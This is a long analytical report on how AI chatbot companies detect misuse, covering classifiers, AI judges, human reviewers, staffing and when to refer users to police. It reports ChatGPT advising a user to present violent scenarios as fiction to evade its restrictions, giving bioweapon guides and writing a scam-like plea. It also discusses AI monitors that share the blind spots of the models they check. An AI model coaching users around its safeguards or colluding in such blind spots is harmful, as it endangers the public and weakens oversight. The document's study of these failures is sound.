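Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers did especially badly in the non-European languages they studied. In their simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent a large share of people's exposure to hateful tweets in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for comparable results, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the classifiers ranked them less accurately. Weak detection therefore increases the number of reviewers needed in languages for which companies tend to employ few.

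Detection performance also varies among Arabic dialects. *What Majority Labels Hide* recommends reporting results for each dialect, because a combined score can look acceptable when the model does poorly on one of them. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, detection was worse in English than in several other European languages.

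An easy way to improve automated detection is to test the model's instructions in different languages instead of assuming they should match the language of the content. For Arabic content, English instructions gave better results than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, even with models built mainly for Arabic.

### When habits change

Detectors can also get worse without anyone altering them, a problem called drift. A classifier learns from old examples, but users pick up new slang, discover new features and invent new schemes. Drift is dangerous because the company is still testing on last year's examples, so the test score stays the same.

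Hash matching can't detect newly generated AI abuse images because they match nothing on the lists of known images. A company that relied on it would catch a falling share of abuse as such images became more common, even if its software worked perfectly. The European Commission cites an increase in reports involving generative AI from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These figures don't measure how far the share caught fell, and some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

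The best protection is to label fresh conversations regularly, including some the software did not flag, and test the detector on them. A sudden drop in flags should prompt the same check, because it may mean that misuse has declined or, equally, that people have started to describe it differently.

### Alerts that never arrive

A detector can also miss plainly alarming messages. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in autumn 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, although they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

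The testers got alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Fowler, who works with the Institute, counts four alerts in all. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a lower number, probably because it covers a smaller part of the testing. Neither figure is a success rate per prompt, since many prompts did not call for an alert and one alert can cover a whole conversation.

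The number of accounts is more informative. If alerts fired on one in four new accounts, the chance of seeing none on 13 accounts would be only about 2%, so the true rate on accounts like these was probably low. But this calculation assumes the accounts are independent, and the alerts may have failed on all of them for the same reason.

OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. After the tests, it disclosed that its systems can take several hours to become active on a newly linked account, which could explain why a 15-minute conversation on a fresh account produced nothing. But Fowler says the testers also saw failures well after those first several hours.

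The Institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager says, though four alerts are too few to establish this. Waiting for a pattern would spare parents a false alarm every time a child writes a sad song lyric, but the system might miss a child who mentions a suicide plan for the first time. An explicit plan should trigger an alert on its own, with history used to decide less certain cases.

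Self-harm alerts to parents can fail before any detector reads the conversation. Testers spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, hinting that the user was a child and eventually writing that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its reply, but OpenAI's age-prediction system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The parent of a child using such an account would get no alert, however good the self-harm classifier was.

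The Institute takes money from philanthropists and from AI companies, including some whose products it rates, and it has called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the service is safer. The Institute has an interest in striking results, but OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its own tests of the whole alert process. Any company with an alert system can set up dummy accounts, send conversations that should trigger an alert, and record whether one arrives and how long it takes. It should do this every week, because no one complains when an alert they weren't expecting fails to arrive.

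### AI models that read whole conversations

Many of these failures occur because a detector has too little context. A natural response is to have a capable language model read the whole conversation and explain its judgement. OpenAI has tried this on ChatGPT's own mistakes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes reasoning models that searched past conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then judged whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

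The AI judges found problems that were visible only across a whole conversation. In one chat, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same kind of question, which was harmless at first but became maddening with repetition. In another, the user asked for help rewriting increasingly desperate messages that begged someone for a gift card. ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money, but it wrote a polished request anyway. The judge recognised a common pattern in romance scams.

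The second case was misuse by the user, and Sheahan calls it a lucky find. The system flagged the conversation because the messages sounded distressed. A calm, satisfied fraudster would not have triggered it. A company that wants to find misuse needs its AI reviewers to search for it directly.

More capable models tend to be more accurate judges. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more real problems with fewer false alarms than OpenAI's older o3 model, and o3 did better than o1. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year earlier, was not good enough. Today's models are probably better still. The test set contained a far higher proportion of bad behaviour than real traffic does, so these scores don't show how precise the models would be in practice.

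Cost depends on how much text the model processes, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an average conversation has 2,000 tokens and a strong model costs $5 per million tokens.

| What the model reads | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 billion conversations in a week | 2 trillion | $10 million |
| The 1 million that a cheap detector flags | 2 billion | $10,000 |
| One transcript of a million words | about 1.3 million | about $7 |

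Reading everything would cost over $500 million a year at these assumed prices. Reading only the flagged conversations would cost less than the wages of a small team, but would miss anything the cheap detector missed. A sensible compromise would be to read the flagged conversations, a random sample of the rest, and the full history of accounts with earlier warnings. AI reviewers have the greatest advantage in the last row, where a person would need about 67 hours to read the transcript.

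Besides the expense, a system that interprets every private conversation in depth is more intrusive than one that looks for particular signs of abuse, even if no employee sees the result. Sheahan's judges also worked on stored conversations after the fact, which is fine for improving a model but too late to respond to an emergency.

The most serious objection to AI reviewers is that they may miss the same cases as the model they check. Suppose a detector and a reviewer each read everything and each miss 20% of serious cases. Together they miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they always miss the same cases. Their agreement then also makes the company more confident than it should be.

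Sheahan's judges came from the same company as the models they judged, and GPT-5 judged some of its own answers. If training had taught a model that a certain kind of flattery was helpful, the model might well approve of that flattery when judging. Starting from the user's mood gives some protection, because the model did not produce that evidence. There is no equivalent evidence when a user gets exactly the harmful help they wanted.

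Choosing a reviewer from another company may not remove the problem. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from the test sets, half of them harmful, without seeing the original labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.92 with each other, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 with the original labels and Claude scored 0.87. Those scores correspond to roughly six, eight and ten disagreements, respectively.

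Each item had only two possible answers, so both models must have disagreed with the original label on about six items. If their disagreements had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about 0.5. Either the original labels were wrong in those six cases or the two models made the same mistake. The agreement scores can't show which, and a company that used one model to check the other would miss these items because the models gave the same answer.

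To find mistakes that both systems make, a company needs information that doesn't come from a model. It can have people read a random sample of the conversations that neither system flagged. It can also work backwards from serious incidents, starting with a police inquiry or a parent's complaint and checking how each system classified the earlier messages.

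## How reliable human reviewers are

Reviewers can correct the software's mistakes only if their own judgements are usually right. Experiments in which people search for rare targets suggest that reviewers who read mostly false flags may miss about three in ten real cases. Reviewers also disagree with each other, often because the rule or the conversation is unclear.

### How often two reviewers agree

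A company can check its reviewers by giving two of them the same items and counting how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when nearly everything is harmless, so researchers use statistics that allow for chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 flagged conversations and each finds misuse in 20 of them.

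| | B: misuse | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misuse | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| A: harmless | 14 | 966 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Two reviewers each find misuse in 20 of the same 1,000 conversations, but only six conversations are on both lists. They agree on 972 conversations, or 97.2%, but two people who each picked 20 at random would agree on about 96.1% (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98). Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore (0.972 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.29. The reviewers disagree on 28 of the 34 conversations in which at least one of them found misuse, and for those 28 users a ban would depend on which reviewer opened the flag.

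In real studies, raw agreement can be high while kappa is low. When Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label tweets, raw agreement on which ones were scams exceeded 97%, but kappa averaged only 0.25. Kappa was 0.71 for adult content and 0.50 for the study's main task, a three-way choice that included hate speech. In *HateModerate* (2023), annotators checking whether examples matched written hate-speech guidelines agreed about 90% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, was 0.52 for hateful examples and 0.81 for harmless ones.

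Careful reviewers can still have a low kappa. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that when few items are positive, changing one label in a sample of 100 can move alpha sharply. A manager should therefore look at the four counts as well as the statistic.

These studies mostly used annotators recruited for research. *Venire* (2024) found only two studies that directly measured how often moderators disagree with one another, both on large Reddit forums. AI companies could easily measure this by sending some flags to two reviewers each.

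### Vague rules, missing context and plain mistakes

Suppose one reviewer bans the fired employee who asked how to hurt someone without leaving evidence, and another dismisses the flag. They may disagree because the rule forbids planning violence but doesn't say whether such a question counts as planning. Or the second reviewer may have read only the flagged message and never seen the earlier question about the car park, or may have been tired and pressed the wrong button.

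A company can learn which of these causes is most common by sending a sample of disputed cases back to the same reviewers some weeks later. If reviewers contradict their own earlier decisions, they are probably making mistakes. If they agree with each other once they have read the whole conversation, they need to see more of it in the review queue. If they keep their answers and cite different parts of the policy, the policy needs rewriting.

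*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found the same pattern in two AI models, which tended to cite different parts of the policy when they disagreed about a post. People who judged these disagreements agreed with each other only weakly (a kappa of 0.27). A company that sends such cases to human reviewers should therefore expect the reviewers to disagree too, and one reviewer's decision may not be enough to settle a case.

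Platforms try to prevent disagreement between reviewers by writing rules that leave little to judgement. *CoPE* (2025) describes policies for frontline teams as "black and white codes", often with instructions on when to escalate a case. Escalation teams can weigh the circumstances, but they are slow and can handle only a tiny fraction of decisions. Exact rules make reviewers more consistent but not necessarily right, as when Facebook removed the Vietnam war photograph. Two reviewers can also agree because both overlooked the same thing.

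### Why people miss rare cases

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They did about 2,000 trials with rare targets and a few hundred with common ones, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later review by Wolfe.

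This happens partly because people become more reluctant to report a target. They raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets, as a classifier does when a company raises its threshold. They also stop searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses in their 60-person experiment to wandering attention.

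*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the experiment with 20 people, but let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. As tools became rare, misses rose sharply among people without the key and much less among those with it. Many people had apparently noticed the tool just after pressing "absent".

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than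 prevalence, but one would expect doctors to be more careful with patients they believed were real.

People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Searchers and targets | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
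|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, tools (2005 experiment) | 7% (in 50% of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Volunteers, tools (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% (in 50%) | 31% (in 2%) |
| The same task with a correction key | 4% (in 50%) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Radiologists, cancers (Evans and colleagues) | 12% (in 50%) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Game players, illegal items (Association for Psychological Science) | 8% (each in over 1%) | 73% (each in under 0.15%) |

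All these people searched pictures, while chatbot reviewers mostly read text. The closest security tests also use images. In *You shall not pass*, people who compared faces to detect fake IDs made more errors on whichever type was rarer, matches or mismatches, even when the rarer type made up as much as 20% of the pairs.

A reviewer who spends five minutes on a conversation is also unlikely to press the wrong key out of habit. But hasty keypresses don't explain every miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified single blood cells as cancerous or not. This task is closer to judging a flag, because each picture showed only one cell, so the students didn't have to search for anything. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.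 The effect on chat reviewers may be smaller or larger than in these experiments, but it would be unwise to assume there is none.

### How filtering changes what reviewers notice

In the earlier example, the original detector sent reviewers about a million flags a week, and fewer than 1% were real. The next table applies the 2005 miss rates (30% where real cases are rare and 7% where they make up about half the queue) to that example.

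| Set-up | Real cases in the queue | Missed by reviewers | Found by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9,500 | 2,850 | 6,650 |
| Better detector | 9,500 | 665 | 8,835 |
| Original detector plus filter | 8,550 | about 600 | about 7,950 |

With the original detector, the software misses 500 real cases and reviewers miss almost six times as many. The filter wrongly discards 950 real cases, but reviewers still find about 1,300 more than they did without it, because real cases are no longer rare in what they read. Reviewers find more cases with the filter as long as they miss fewer than about 22% of those that remain. If they missed 12%, as the radiologists did, instead of 7%, they would still find about 7,500.

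This is a strong argument for filtering, but the remaining flags are probably harder to judge than assumed in the table. Reviewers used to finding misuse in half their cases may also start to see it in harmless ones. The radiologists wrongly recalled 27% of healthy patients when cancer was common and 20% when it was rare, though chance could explain the difference.

A particular harm can be rare even in a queue where many flags are correct. If half the flags are real but nearly all of those are fraud, a planned attack may be as rare as the rarest items in the game. Reviewers' habits may also carry over from one queue to another. *How one block of trials influences the next* found that the share of diseased skin in one set of pictures affected people's judgements of the next set. A reviewer who spends the morning dismissing junk reports may therefore be a poor choice for the threat queue that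 afternoon.

### Accepting the software's verdict

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can make people follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem the system didn't flag.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested how 2,784 people checked AI suggestions, a task close to moderation. The participants extracted greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports. They were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra effort, and common performance incentives made no difference. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected it less.

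People can reject an AI's correct advice more often than they follow its wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft with an AI's advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and rejecting correct advice was more common in both. The experiment did not test whether people overlook things when the software gives no warning.

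The kind of mistake chatbot reviewers make probably depends on what share of the flags are correct. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 false alarms has good reason to expect the next flag to be false too, and will tend to reject it even when it is correct. Once a filter has raised the share of correct flags to 46%, the same reviewer has more reason to trust a flag and may wrongly uphold a ban on a legitimate user, such as a novelist.

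The design of the review screen can make either mistake more common. If a reviewer can confirm a ban with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss the flag, more innocent people will lose their accounts. The two decisions should take about the same effort. A label such as "low risk" could similarly lead reviewers to dismiss flags they should have confirmed, so it would be safer to show it only after the reviewer has decided.

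*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) proposes that moderators decide in advance where to trust a model, instead of judging its advice item by item. A company could, for example, let software handle copied spam automatically but require a person to read every apparent threat. This reserves reviewers' time for decisions where their judgement matters.

### Speed targets

Content moderators often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 125 words in 30 seconds and 1,250 in five minutes. A reviewer would have to skip more than half of a 3,000-word conversation to meet a five-minute target.

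The experimental evidence on speed comes from visual search rather than moderation. Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been answering 231 milliseconds faster just before they missed a rare tool than just before they found one. But when other researchers penalised people for answering too fast, miss rates stayed relatively high. Reviewers need enough time to read, but giving them more time doesn't guarantee that they will use it well.

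A correction key is very easy to provide, so reviewers should be able to reopen their recent decisions without a penalty. The key mainly helps with slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that in more difficult searches, a chance to correct the answer did not remove the low-prevalence effect. Workload targets should also allow for the length of a case, or reviewers will have a reason to rush the long conversations where a pattern is hardest to see.

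### What exposure does to reviewers

In 2018 Selena Scola, a former moderator, sued Facebook over unsafe working conditions, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million. The settlement covered 11,250 moderators, who were each to receive at least $1,000, and up to $50,000 if diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Agrees to Pay $52 Million in Settlement With Moderators*. That averages about $4,600 a person before any legal fees. Facebook also promised on-site coaching and tools that give moderators more control over how they view images, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Scarred Facebook moderators to get $52M for mental health*.

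The head of mental health services at a Kenyan hospital diagnosed PTSD and other conditions in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for an outsourcing firm. Lawyers filed the diagnoses in a Nairobi court in December 2024 as part of a lawsuit against Meta and the firm, Samasource (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). The Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused 'severe PTSD'* reported that about 190 people were suing, which would mean that roughly three-quarters had a diagnosis. People who become ill are more likely to sue, so this isn't the rate among all moderators, but it is still a large number of serious illnesses for one contractor's workforce.

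There is less evidence about people who work for AI companies. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* drew on court records about 30 former workers in Kenya and linked their injuries to moderating posts and to training the algorithms behind the platforms. *When Testing AI Tests Us* discusses red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful material so that the company can fix it. They repeatedly have to think up abuse as well as look at it, and record how harmful each result was.

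Chatbot reviewers see fewer violent videos than Facebook's moderators did, but the Sama workers reported that text can also be harmful. A reviewer may read a suicidal person's messages and never learn whether that person survived.

Harm to reviewers also makes review less reliable. Research on police and social workers links exposure to other people's suffering with burnout and sickness absence. If each of 54 reviewers took two more weeks of sick leave a year, the company would need two more people to cover. Losing experienced reviewers would be worse, because their replacements would take time to learn the policy.

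### What better review costs

The next table compares the staffing needs of several remedies for the better detector's queue of 19,500 flags a week. Reading every flag, at five minutes each, takes 1,625 hours a week, or 54 reviewers.

| Remedy | Extra hours a week | Extra reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader for every flag, third for the 10% in dispute | 1,790 | 60 |
| Second reader for every dismissed flag | 890 | 30 |
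| Two more readers for the 5% likeliest to be disputed | 163 | 5 |
| One test case for every five real flags | 325 | 11 |
| One test case for every 50 real flags | 33 | 1 |
| Blind second reading of a 5% sample | 81 | 3 |
| Reading time cut from 30 to 25 hours per reviewer | 0 | 11 |

The 10% and 5% shares are assumptions.

The most expensive remedy is to have two people review each case and a third when they disagree, as Australia's Breast Screen Victoria does with radiologists reading mammograms. A second reader helps only if the two tend to miss different cases, and the same is true of using two AI systems. Experiments have produced different results on how much double reading helps when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

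Adding votes can even increase errors. In Epping and colleagues' blood-cell experiment, the average person missed more than half of the cancerous cells, so the majority vote of seven people missed even more. In a later trial, in which 20% of the cells were cancerous, the researchers averaged nine people's probability estimates and corrected the average for its known bias, and misses fell to about 9%. Having nine people review every flag would take about 14,600 hours a week, so this method suits a small test set better than a live queue.

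Rereading only the dismissed flags is more efficient, since the missed cases are among them. If second readers found half of the 665 cases that reviewers missed, each case found would take about 2.7 hours of reading. With the original detector's million flags, each would take about 59 hours. Improving detection therefore also greatly reduces the work of checking reviewers. *Venire* describes a system that requires even less work by predicting which cases moderators will disagree about and sending only those to a panel. It would probably miss cases that everyone gets wrong for the same reason.

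Seeded test cases are items with known answers that a company mixes into the real queue. Becker and colleagues studied a similar method with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The researchers mixed 50 test trials into 250 real ones. Every test trial contained a T, and the students got feedback on each. They found more of the rare real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. But the benefit depended on how often the tests contained the same kind of target as the real trials, so seeding a queue with fraud would probably do little to help reviewers notice planned attacks.

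Test cases may be no better than a second reader for the same amount of work. Chen and Howe compared the two and found no convincing difference in people's ability to tell targets from harmless items. In the second of their two experiments, test cases led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms. Epping and colleagues saw the same trade-off among 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where a third of the images were tests. Raising the share of cancerous cells in the tests from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

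A company that only wants to measure its reviewers needs far fewer tests. One test for every 50 real flags would give 390 tests a week. If the team misses 20% of them, the standard error of that week's measured miss rate is about two percentage points. Each reviewer would see only seven tests a week, so it would take months to compare individuals fairly. Airports already project fake weapons into scans of real bags and retrain screeners who miss too many. A chatbot company would have to make sure that reviewers who correctly catch a fake attacker don't report it to the police.

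In blind review, the second reader sees neither the software's score nor the first reviewer's decision. This takes no longer than an ordinary second reading and measures agreement more accurately. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) recommends a similar check for appeals, in which people judge a sample of successful appeals again without knowing the outcome. Hiding the score from every first reader would take more time if it also hid which passage the software flagged. One extra minute per flag would add 325 hours of work a week.

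Specialist queues let reviewers learn one policy well and see a rare harm more often. They may not add reading hours, but they divide the staff. Each round-the-clock queue needs six people, so nine queues would occupy all 54 reviewers, even if some queues were nearly empty. A sensible compromise would be specialists for threats and child abuse and a general queue for the rest.

Specialisation also concentrates the worst material on a few people. Companies such as Facebook have tried to protect moderators by altering disturbing images. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined this approach. Blurring doesn't work for a chat that someone has to read closely, so limits on reading time matter more there. Rotating people between queues spreads the exposure without adding reading hours, but the company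 has to train more people for each specialism. Cutting each reviewer's reading time by five hours a week would require 11 more reviewers.

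## Deciding when to tell the police

Reviewers can open a flag in time and see that it is serious but still fail to prevent an attack, because the company's rules may forbid them to call the police. This is roughly what happened before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The shooting made AI companies' referrals to the police a political issue.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

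OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's role in the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). Most of the other dates come from press reports.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | A user describes gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Software flags the account, employees review it, and OpenAI bans the user without telling the police. |
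| Some months before 26 February 2026 | OpenAI starts to loosen its criteria for referrals. |
| 10 February 2026 | The user, aged 18, kills eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. |
| After her name becomes public | OpenAI discovers that she had a second account and tells the police about it. |
| 20 February | The Wall Street Journal reveals that employees had debated a referral. |
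| 24 February | Canadian ministers meet OpenAI's leaders. |
| 26 February | OpenAI writes that it would refer the account if it found it today. |
| April | Sam Altman apologises to the town. |

About a dozen employees took part in the June debate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Journal's report. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided not to.

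In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's software picked out the right person from hundreds of millions of users, and people read the messages. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the account was found by systems that scan for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence. None of the reports cites a review backlog as a cause. A dozen people were already discussing this one user, and a larger review team would probably have reached the same decision because the managers would have applied the same rule.

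OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it later missed the user's second account. More investigators or better matching might have helped, because a user's return after a ban for violent content gives the company a reason to reconsider its first decision.

The chatbot's own safeguards may have failed too. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised the user to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its restrictions (summarised in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, The Canadian Press, 2026). If the exchanges took place on the account that OpenAI banned, the employees who debated it may have had stronger evidence than O'Leary's letter suggests. If they took place on the second account, OpenAI didn't connect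 them to her until after the shooting.

### How the rule excluded the case

A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The user attacked eight months later, so the managers may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. If so, they applied the rule correctly, and the rule itself was at fault.

Requiring a threat to be imminent helps avoid mistaken referrals, because many people who write about violence in June will have lost interest by February. But an early warning gives police more time to find out whether someone has weapons, or to arrange help. A company that refers only imminent threats loses that time in every case.

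O’Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which is narrower than the "risk" in the spokeswoman's version because a person can be dangerous without typing out a plan. Two reviewers using different versions could disagree about the same conversation, so a company should settle on one.

OpenAI's newer criteria still mention imminent and credible risk, but the user no longer has to discuss a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June account is only weak evidence that the new rule is better, because everyone who applies the rule to that account knows how the case ended. A fairer test would be to give a mixture of old cases to staff who don't know the outcomes and count how many they would refer. This would also show how many harmless people they would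 refer to the police under the new rule.

Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the conversations. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and the Tumbler Ridge shooter's interactions with its products. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. The Canadian Press (2026), in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that the company has asked a court to review the order.

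O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the work had probably begun before the shooting. If the company had reread its recent bans for violence under the new criteria, it might have referred the account in time. If it had banned 2,000 people for violent content in the previous year, rereading their cases at half an hour each would have taken 1,000 hours, or one week's reading for 33 reviewers. A company that lowers its threshold should reopen the cases that fell just short of the old threshold.

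Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police can combine information from several sources. According to The Decoder, for example, the user had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, which OpenAI had no obvious way to see. But the police might have visited her and found no grounds to act.

### A Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026, by contrast, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and told the police. Deputies arrested her at home. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the local station WINK News broke the story on 30 September. Court records show a felony charge that same day, four days after the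 first message.

This does not show that Anthropic has a better rule than OpenAI. The Florida messages named a target and mentioned a weapon, so they might well have met even OpenAI's old threshold. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The policy is broad and doesn't require the harm to be imminent, but it covers only what the company may disclose, and reviewers also need to know which cases they must report.

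The woman later said she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. Prosecutors have charged her under a law against written or electronic threats of mass shootings and terrorism, and no court had convicted her when these reports appeared. She may have been planning an attack or venting to an AI in what she thought was a private conversation.

Her case also shows why it is hard to learn from referrals. There is no attack whether police stop a real attacker or arrest someone who was only venting, so a company can't count a peaceful outcome as a success. It would learn more by asking the police whether they found anything, such as a weapon or a written plan.

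### Questions about biological weapons

Hundreds of users have reportedly asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought high-school biology students could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

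These reports describe only questions that users asked. Many of the users may have been students, novelists or people testing the chatbot, and executives reportedly worried about blocking health researchers. Someone who does intend to make a weapon may also be months away from having one, so a rule that requires an imminent threat will exclude almost every case of this kind.

Suspending a user is a poor substitute for telling the police if the chatbot has already answered, and it stops the company from seeing what a dangerous user asks next. The number of possible victims is far larger than in a shooting, which is a reason to tell the police even when the probability of harm is lower.

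### What a lower threshold costs

The next example uses assumed figures to show how quickly mistaken referrals increase when a company lowers its threshold. A referral is mistaken if the user would not have attacked anyone. Suppose a company's specialists sort worrying users into four groups over three months.

| What the user wrote | Users | Share who would attack | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
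| Target, means and timing | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Two of those three | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Repeated violent scenarios, no clear target | 4,000 | 0.2% | 8 |
| One alarming message | 40,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

The company refers everyone above a chosen line. The staffing column uses the earlier figure of 12 hours of staff time for each referral.

| Groups referred | Referrals | Attackers referred | Mistaken referrals | Extra mistakes per extra attacker | Reviewers needed |
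|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top group | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 | 3 |
| Top two | 500 | 18 | 482 | 49 | 15 |
| Top three | 4,500 | 26 | 4,474 | 499 | 138 |
| All four | 44,500 | 30 | 44,470 | 9,999 | 1,369 |

Based on press descriptions of her messages, the Tumbler Ridge user would probably have belonged to the third group. To refer her, the company would have to refer 4,000 people like her, of whom 3,992 would never attack anyone. It would also need about nine times as many staff for referrals as it needs for the top two groups, and the police would need enough staff to handle 346 reports a week.

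Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the police achieve and what mistakes cost. Counting only deaths and serious injuries, a referral does more good than harm when:

- p × s × H > (1 − p) × w

Here p is the chance that the user will attack, s is the chance that the police prevent the attack, H is the number of people the attack would kill or seriously injure, and w is the average number of people killed or seriously injured by a mistaken police visit. Suppose police prevent half of attacks, an average attack has two victims, and one mistaken visit in 1,000 ends in a serious injury. The company should then refer users whose chance of attacking is above about 0.1%, which includes the third group but not the fourth. If an average attack has one victim, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%, which is roughly the third group's chance of attacking.

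For a biological attack with 10,000 victims, the same formula gives a threshold of one in five million. No reviewer can estimate a probability that small, so the result can't serve as a working rule, but it suggests a company shouldn't dismiss these cases just because no attack is imminent. Specialists could first check whether the user has a plausible professional reason, has asked how to obtain materials or has returned under another account, then refer the cases that still look dangerous to the police.

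The formula omits some harms of a mistaken referral, including fear, arrest and loss of privacy. It is also accurate only if people keep writing as they did before. If attackers learn that the company refers more people, some will stop typing anything revealing. In the example, lowering the threshold to include the third group raises the number of attackers referred from 18 to 26. That gain would disappear if about 31% of attackers stopped typing anything revealing.

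### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed 200 or more referrals for the third quarter of 2026, roughly one for every six million weekly users. In the example, 200 referrals would cover everyone in the top group and some of the next group.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave little evidence. Rijo notes that it did not publish the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter. It also did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. If the next figure is higher, OpenAI may be finding more plots or just referring more doubtful cases.

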